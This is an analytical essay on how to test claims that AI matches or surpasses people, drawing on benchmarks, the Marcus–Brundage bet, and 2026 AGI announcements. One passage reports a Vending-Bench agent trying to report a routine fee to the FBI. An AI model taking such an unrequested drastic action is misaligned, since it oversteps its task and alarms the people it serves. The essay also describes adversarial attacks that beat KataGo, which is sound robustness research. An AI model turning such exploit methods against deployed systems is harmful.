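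The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments therefore did not depend on AGI when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Microsoft's licence through 2032 also became non-exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He now called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes from The New Stack.

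### Income as a test

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has used a cruder financial test. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg notes that Huang did not mention this benchmark when he announced AGI again in September. The analyst Gil Luria told her that the idea remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds a billion-dollar business.

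Even a success would prove little, because viral apps depend heavily on luck. If millions of agents each launched one, a few might get rich without being especially clever. Nearly every person would fail the test too. Income is also a flawed measure because the price of a skill collapses once anyone can copy it for almost nothing, so an AI could make a kind of work nearly worthless by being very good at it.

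Halperin would look at the whole economy instead. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes some of that to spending on data centres. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term US Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin takes this as a sign that investors were disappointed. Interest rates reflect investors' expectations, though, and these may be wrong about what a model can do.

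### Ten tasks and a bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

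Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything
- read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives, including what the text only implies
- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it

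Two of the ten tasks require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description. The last four are at the limit of what anyone can do. Three of them are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. The tenth is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

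The conditions are sensible. Ten unrelated systems don't count, though some tailoring to a task is allowed. A panel of judges decides whether each task is feasible with modest resources, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be fair to him. The 54 forecasters on a Metaculus page about the bet gave him a 17% chance.

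The only public count by late 2026 comes from Marcus (2026), who wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he wrote before the Riemann proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. That is impressive evidence on the tenth task but doesn't complete it, because the clarified rules require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A judge would also have to decide whether a theorem is a "scientific" discovery, and how much of it was the work of the mathematician who found the proof with Claude. The two prize-winning writing tasks seem further off, since thezvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

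A score of zero is probably too low for the easier tasks. Astra's results on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, for instance, are close to what the video-game task requires. But there are only six ordinary and expert tasks, so a system that passes them all still needs two of the hardest four to reach eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects, fairly, that several tasks describe superintelligence. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues tangible, but the list is older than their definition, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, but a system could match most adults and still pass only six.

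### Tests that imitate paid work

Some benchmarks give models tasks from real work and compare the results with what professionals produce. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, supplied tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

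These percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts scores more than 50%. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties and the rest split evenly, it scores 60%. In GDPval, the model also gets a complete brief and has to produce one finished product, whereas real jobs include finding out what the client wants and starting again when the client changes their mind.

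The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include video animation, architecture and data analysis, and they took the original freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

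The best score was nearly 48% on one test and 2.5% on another a month later because the second test's projects are longer and involve more kinds of files, and a single serious flaw can make a whole project unacceptable. An AI that does most of the steps well may therefore finish very few jobs. Both launch scores are from 2025 and shouldn't be taken as estimates of what agents could do a year later.

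AutomationBench, which tests agents on routine business processes carried out through software, is a more recent measure of progress. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, reports OpenAI's figures, in which Astra scored 41.4% in September 2026, more than double the 18.1% of the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these scores are percentages of the benchmark, they can show that Astra is better than Sol at such work, but not that it is better than an office worker. Usefulness also may not improve as fast as reasoning. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways.

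### Vending machines and birthday parties

Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a small business going. In the original simulation, from early 2025, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash over many simulated weeks. The one person who tried it ended with $844, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200. But the model was erratic, and in one run it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a second version, which simulates a full year.

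Results with real customers were worse. In spring 2025 an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. By December, newer models with better software had made loss-making weeks rare. That month, journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give stock away, and it lost money too.

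So Cotra's January 2026 remark no longer holds if it means that models cannot turn a profit, because they had already done so in simulation and in an office with people to help. The remark was much more accurate about a machine that has to deal with strangers who are trying to cheat it. A late-2026 model might well cope with them, but a higher score in the simulation or another good month in Anthropic's office would not establish that, since people there still stock the fridge.

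Cotra attributed the shortfall to weaknesses in learning on the job and in long-term memory. In Planned Obsolescence (August 2026), she scored ten forecasts about what AI would do that year, and the results for everyday tasks fit that explanation. Organising a birthday party for about 20 guests, with invitations, a cake and dietary restrictions, seemed like it "should be super easy", but she knew of no clear case of an agent doing it from start to finish. Agents were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be the obstacles. The model Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But agents playing the card game Slay the Spire won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with a harness built for that game.

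By contrast, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra warns that the tasks in her forecasts are easier for AI than typical work, partly because she picked tasks that are easy to specify. Planning a wedding, for example, has no answer key and depends on other people, such as caterers, who may not respond.

### What else these tests measure

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that defining AGI by economically useful work weakens an idea that originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, makes the opposite case, that the important question is no longer whether AI can think but whether it can "hold down a job". Holding down a job requires some flexibility, because something unexpected happens most weeks. Completing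 a list of work tasks requires less, so the objection is stronger against GDPval than against Nilsson's test.

A machine could also take the exams that qualify people for a job, but Legg and Hutter's objection to giving machines tests designed for people applies here too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who also framed the proof-checking task in the bet, gives a similar warning about vocational exams. An exam for electricians need not check whether a candidate can recognise a wet floor, since every human candidate can.

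A more practical problem is that employment depends on demand, law and trust as well as ability. A machine that never made a mistake still couldn't dispense drugs where only a licensed pharmacist may do so. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the work itself, as GDPval does, instead of counting who gets hired. But they should be careful about dismissing distrust, which may come from prejudice or from experience. A client who won't let an agent handle the accounts unsupervised may have seen it invent invoices. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the ability exists. That seems plausible for software companies that are already automating their own research, but less so for pharmacies.

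Whether machines do "most" work also depends on when the list of jobs was made. Suppose there are 100 jobs and machines take over 60 of them. Machines now do most of the jobs on the original list. If the 60 displaced people move into new jobs that the machines cannot do, the machines' share of the jobs people currently hold falls back to zero, although the machines are no less capable. Fixing the list avoids this, but an old list may not test general intelligence. A list made when most Americans worked on farms would have been largely ploughing and harvesting, which machines can do without being generally intelligent. The best remedy is probably to fix the list and its weights at a stated date, require one system to do the work, and publish a new list alongside the old one every few years.

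Leaving out physical work can reverse the answer. Suppose computer work earns 55% of all wages and manual work the other 45%, and an AI outperforms people at four-fifths of the computer work but none of the manual work. That amounts to 80% of computer work but only 44% of all work, so the AI meets the "most" threshold only if manual work is excluded. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that their bet would not depend on advances in hardware. That is reasonable for a bet about intelligence. Nilsson's list, which includes a cleaner and a roofer's helper, is a better guide to whether machines could do without people, because data centres need physical maintenance such as roof repairs.

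## What a comparison between a machine and a person must settle

GDPval compares a model with individual professionals, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with percentiles of skilled adults, and part of the bet between Marcus and Brundage compares AI with people who win Pulitzers and Oscars. A machine could be ahead in one of these comparisons and behind in the other two. A claim that a machine is "smarter than a human" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies six things: which people are compared; which tasks they do; how the scores are combined; what time, money and tools each side gets; whether typical or worst-case performance counts; and what is credited with the result.

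### Which people

A weak human benchmark can make almost any machine look good. Collins (2024) gives an example from 2023 in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*. Researchers took 195 questions that people had asked doctors on Reddit and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5. Independent raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the doctors' answers. But the doctors were answering strangers on a forum, presumably in their spare time. The result is therefore decent evidence that the chatbot wrote better forum posts, but much weaker evidence that it gave better advice than a doctor would in a clinic.

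Testers can also overstate how fast people are. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) took its human times from the five fastest people to solve each of 50 online mathematics puzzles, but nearly everyone who attempts the puzzles takes longer. The paper also acknowledges that some of those record times may come from people who had help from an AI, in which case the human baseline would partly measure AI performance.

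How good "the best human" is depends on how many people the testers can afford to recruit. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. On average, the better of two people picked at random from a group is at the group's 67th percentile, while the best of 99 is at the 99th. So a machine that beats "the best expert" on a task may have beaten a fairly ordinary expert.

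Percentiles avoid some of this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends calculating what share of people a system outperforms in a large sample of adults from all backgrounds who have finished secondary school. That sample seems right for a claim about people in general, but it would be of little use for a claim about mathematicians because it would include hardly any.

Nobody can give the same exam to all of humanity, or even to all chemists. The nearest substitute is a problem that an entire field has failed to solve for generations. This makes the Riemann proof an interesting case, although it allows a comparison on only one problem.

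Many benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% of the articles included a comparison with people. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

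### Which tasks

A score is evidence of an ability only if the test measures that ability, a property that researchers call construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of it. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many reported leads could be due to chance. The review ends with papers from 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for the benchmarks behind claims made in 2026.

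Comparisons can mislead when the test questions were chosen for convenience. AIME, a mathematics exam for American school pupils, bans calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME results would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. A pupil who can solve the problems can usually handle larger numbers too, given a calculator and enough time.

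Psychologists check a test's validity partly by looking at which other tests agree with it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this method to AI. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should be less closely related to scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics benchmark were as closely related to French vocabulary scores as to scores on other mathematics benchmarks, they might mostly reflect how much text each model had trained on.

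Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is a more familiar problem. GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models' scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Such a drop can happen without cheating, because developers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and those methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. Keeping some questions secret helps, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends that an independent party audit the tasks and results.

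### How to combine the scores

A test might have three tasks: planning a repair, ordering the parts and fitting them. A person might succeed 60% of the time at each, and a machine 95% of the time at planning and at ordering but only 10% at fitting.

| Way of combining the scores | Person (60, 60, 60) | Machine (95, 95, 10) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 66.7 | Machine |
| Median | 60 | 95 | Machine |
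| Geometric mean | 60 | about 45 | Person |
| Minimum | 60 | 10 | Person |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and it penalises a low score much more heavily than the ordinary mean does. No rule in the table is the correct one for every purpose. If customers buy plans, orders and fittings separately, the mean is a reasonable summary. If a repair needs all three steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, the person completes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of repairs, and the machine completes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 9%. The geometric mean ranks them in the same order because it comes from the same product. (If the machine plans and orders while the person fits, they complete 54%.)

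Each rule has a weakness. A single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, so a machine that scored 95, 95 and 0 would rank below a person who scored 1 on everything. The mean depends on how the tasks are weighted, and equal weighting is also a choice. In this example, the person overtakes the machine on the mean once fitting counts for more than about 41% of the total, so anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose the winner.

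Testing for dominance avoids the argument about how to weight the tasks. One side dominates if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Neither side dominates here, and the machine would have to raise its fitting score from 10 to 60 to do so. It would then be level or ahead under every weighting, and under any other rule in which a higher score on a task never lowers the overall result.

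But dominance is very hard to achieve on a long list, and hard to demonstrate. Suppose a machine is better than people at all 100 tasks, and each task's test has a 95% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 tests come out right is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A tester who required the machine to win every test would almost certainly reject it, even though it is better at every task. It makes more sense to report each task's score with its margin of error, and to treat a large, repeatable deficit as a failure and a tiny one as noise.

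### Time, money and tools

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gave one response per run. It is unclear which side this favoured, because a contestant could abandon a bad idea after an hour and start again, but the AI presumably needed far less than five hours.

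*TasteVal* controlled the conditions much more tightly. The experts and the AI systems had the same computing budget and the same amount of time, and both used Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A difference in scores is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in judgement, although the experts had spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand.

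A comparison needs to report cost even when the machine and the person are given equal time, because their costs can still differ. A system that beats an accountant for £5 a tax return could put accountants out of work, while one that costs £5,000 a return would mainly interest researchers, even though both systems might get the same score and both results could be correct.

The number of attempts also changes the result. If a system solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 97% chance of solving it at least once. This is a real advantage when a right answer is easy to recognise, as when a computer can check a proof, but much less of one when somebody has to read ten legal briefs to find the good one. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain of "benchmaxxing", in which developers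 rerun a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power until they get a peak score. Comparing a machine's best score from many attempts with the score of a person who took the test once would put the person at a disadvantage.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

These choices matter even more for claims of superintelligence, because a machine could surpass people in several ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises three that he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work they can divide up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice.

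Whether each kind of superintelligence would beat people depends on the terms of the comparison. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours, so it would easily win a timed contest, but a person given a year might produce the same answer. A million copies of a competent programmer would beat any one programmer, but perhaps not a software industry of similar size. Only a quality superintelligence would keep its lead over a person who had more time and many colleagues.

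A machine may be ahead only because it gets more work done in the same time. To check, testers could give the human side ten times as long, then add a team, and see whether the gap closes. If it does, the machine may still be extremely valuable, since most people would benefit from getting a year's work done in a day. But the result would not show that the machine can think of anything people can't.

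One objection, which resembles Hassabis's argument about brains and Turing machines, is that a difference in quality may only be a difference in speed, since a person with pencil, paper and endless patience could carry out the steps of any computer program. But the calculation might take a person millions of years, which is why the definition includes the words "in practice". The person could also follow every step correctly without understanding the answer.

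### What gets the credit

A developer might claim superiority for a model alone, a model with its harness, several models together, or a person working with a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* argues for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what users interact with and outsiders often cannot take it apart. It admits that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. Testing the whole system is sensible as long as the claim of superiority is also about the whole system.

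A company's models may each do something remarkable without any one of them being general. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and checked it, so the proof isn't evidence of what Astra can discover. Several models may fairly count as one system if software sends each task to the right model without human help, but if an engineer chooses the model, some of the credit should go to the engineer.

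A person's contribution is harder to isolate when the person also uses a model. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, two people attempted each task, with about four hours to work. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the competing agent, so the test compared a model working alone with people who could work with that model. The stronger human attempt beat the agent on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead overall. This suggests that a good human partner still added something, but the evidence is weak because there were only two human attempts per task and the agent's score was an average over successful builds only.

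To find out whether a person and a machine each contribute to their joint work, testers would need three groups: people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine. The machine contributes if the pair does better than the person alone, and the person contributes if the pair also does better than the machine alone. A result from the pair only, such as a proof by a mathematician working with Claude, doesn't show what either contributed.

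### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Machines can also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics to explain this. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so they seem to expect things to fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

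Sometimes a failure does reflect a lack of ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he still failed after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, it was more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability.

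Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair in this sense, and illustrates them with programs that recognise pictures:

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the programs look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered picture also tended to see a dog.
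- **Limit the person like the machine.** Programs confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd until one remembers that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each side a suitable version of the task.** People recognise a cropped picture well until the crop gets slightly too small, and then they suddenly can't. Programs at first seemed to decline gradually instead, but researchers had selected the crops for people. With crops selected for programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

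In another experiment, nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing when they had to say whether two abstract shapes were the same, and none of the excuses above seemed to apply. Those networks are now very old, so the finding is no guide to current models, but testers should still rule out such excuses. If a chatbot fails a visual puzzle typed in as rows of digits, for example, they should find out whether people can solve it in that form and whether the chatbot can solve it from a picture.

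### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Even under fair conditions, a comparison must settle whether to judge a system by its typical games or its worst ones. The clearest case is the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Computers have played Go better than any human for about a decade.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it looks ahead before it moves. Its search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

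Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary's first strategy was to get KataGo to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against a version that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

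So the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

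The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats a program that beats professionals, so the amateurs, the adversary and the program can't be ranked in a single order of strength. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the paper's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anybody.

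KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. That worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test at just 32 visits. It didn't work for long against new training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design was at fault. New or retrained adversaries still won many games:

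| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Attacks took more computation, and one new adversary that beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. But in 2024 the programs still mishandled rings that amateurs quickly learn to handle. In Firestone's terms, this looks like a lack of competence, because neither much more search nor many practice games with rings fixed it.

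The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine. Nobody can play thousands of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so nobody knows what weaknesses such a search would find in people. A champion who lost to a strange trick would also study it and probably not lose to it again, whereas a fixed copy of KataGo will keep losing until somebody retrains it. The expert's success weakens this objection, though, because he needed only game records to win.

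KataGo is superhuman at Go if the word refers to results against ordinary opponents, but not if it means never making a blunder that an amateur would avoid. Which meaning matters depends on the use. A student who wants a strong practice partner can ignore KataGo's blunders with rings of stones, but a bank whose software faces criminals can't assume that its opponents will behave normally. The case proves that a system with excellent average results can still have a serious weakness. It doesn't prove that every superhuman system has one, because Go programs may be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues concede.

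### When critics move the standard

People who build AI complain that critics name a test and then, once a machine passes it, say the test never mattered. Chess is the usual example. Before Deep Blue, many people thought that beating the world champion would take real intelligence, and afterwards many of them decided that it took mostly calculation.

Some of this is reasonable. When a program that can do nothing else wins at chess, people learn something about chess as a test, and they should use it. But a critic who would have rejected any result has not learned anything from this one. The best way to tell the difference is to have critics say in advance what a result would show. According to Live Science, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says his organisation made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It did not change its standard when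 it said so again after testing Astra. Marcus also committed himself in advance, by listing ten tasks and staking money on them. Critics who won't name any result that would change their minds shouldn't expect developers to keep trying to satisfy them.

Critics can also hold machines to a standard that no person could meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks, because sceptics examine the machine's performance closely but hardly examine the human's. People also misremember, contradict themselves and make things up. Firestone gives the example of Brain-Score, which rates how "brain-like" a program is by how closely it matches human results. A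 small child would almost certainly get a low rating for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

A standard that sounds moderate can exclude most people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system that scores above the human median in all ten of the paper's mental faculties. If people's scores in the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same. The scores are related, so the true share is higher, but it is still less than half unless the same people are above the median in all ten.

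One way to check a standard is to apply it to people. If ordinary adults fail it, a machine's failure can't show that the machine is below their level. The standard may still be right for a different claim. Tests that nobody passes are fair when the claim is that a machine is superintelligent, because that means it can do more than any person. An airline may also require an autopilot to make fewer mistakes than a pilot, but that is a safety requirement, and the autopilot could fail it while flying better than most pilots.

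### What a well-supported claim states

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a baseline have to explain why. A claim that a machine is smarter than people needs at least that much, and should state:

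- who the people were, and whether the machine beat their average, their best or a team
- which tasks the test covered, why they represent the ability in the claim, and how the testers checked for leaked answers
- the score on each task with its margin of error, and a rule for combining scores that the testers fixed beforehand
- the time, money, tools, practice and number of attempts on each side
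- how the system does on a typical day, and what happened when somebody tried hard to make it fail
- the exact model and harness, any other models involved, and everything that people did to help

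## The claims of 2026 examined

None of the best-known claims of 2026 came with all of that information. In February, four academics argued in Nature that AI had reached human-level intelligence. In September, two executives said that AGI had arrived or begun, and in November Musk said that superintelligence had.

### The comment in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, conclude that AI already has human-level intelligence in their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026). They count a system as generally intelligent if it is competent in many fields and reasonably deep in each, as ordinary people are. They do not require it to be perfect, master every task, think as people do or be superintelligent. No human would meet the first two of those requirements.

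Chen and colleagues take some of their evidence from the Turing test. In a version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. GPT-4.5 had been prompted to play a particular sort of person, and judges chose it only 36% of the time without that prompt. Chen and colleagues also cite harder achievements, such as gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

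Chen and colleagues' best argument is that machines should be judged intelligent by the same rule as people. People infer a colleague's intelligence from what she says and does in many situations, without looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires a body, so even if they are right about intelligence, their argument does not show whether a machine could look after itself.

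Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that the comment mistakes statistical approximation for general intelligence. A colleague has read perhaps a few thousand books, so if she gives good answers in twenty fields, she most likely understands them. A model trained on much of the internet might instead be reproducing patterns from other people's answers. This is a serious objection to evidence from exams and conversation, but it is weaker when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no answer to reproduce. In mathematics, the objection was much weaker by November than it had been in February.

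Chen and colleagues did not give people and machines the same set of tests. GPT-5 scored well below an educated adult on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, partly because it could not store new memories. The two groups disagree more about what should count as general intelligence than about what the models could do. A person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent, which supports Chen and colleagues, but that person would struggle in most jobs.

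### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

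Both men had a commercial interest in their claims. Brockman's company, OpenAI, makes Astra, and Huang's company, Nvidia, makes chips and is a major partner of OpenAI. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Since neither man named a test, the fairest approach is to consider Astra's best available results. Brockman pointed to one on launch day, when he posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale.

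### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. An agent chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Suppose a level contains a blue square, some grey walls and a yellow shape. The agent presses a direction and the square moves. It steers the square into the yellow shape, a wall disappears, and the agent guesses that the goal is behind the gap. If the next level has two yellow shapes and only one removes a wall, the agent has to revise its theory.

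ARC Prize also counts actions, because an agent could stumble on a solution by trying everything. Its baseline is the number of actions the median person needed. Astra used fewer than that on 96% of levels and, according to Live Science, 51.7% fewer per level on average.

This comes close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but the action count covers only practice inside the game. It leaves out whatever Astra learned about games, mazes and keys in training, which Chollet's formula would count against Astra. People also start with years of experience of objects and games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but nobody has measured how much prior knowledge either side had.

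### Two scores for one model

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The standard harness treats every developer's model alike. The adapter preserves OpenAI's "reasoning state", the model's working from earlier moves, between requests. A game takes many requests because the model needs the result of each action before it chooses the next. Without the preserved state, it presumably has to reconstruct its earlier aims and reasoning from the record of the game.

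A chess player in the same situation would have the list of moves so far but would forget her plan after every turn. She would still play some good chess, but would waste a lot of time and sometimes abandon a sound plan. The 99.9% score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people in ARC Prize's baseline kept their memories between moves. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because rival developers have no access to the adapter, according to Live Science.

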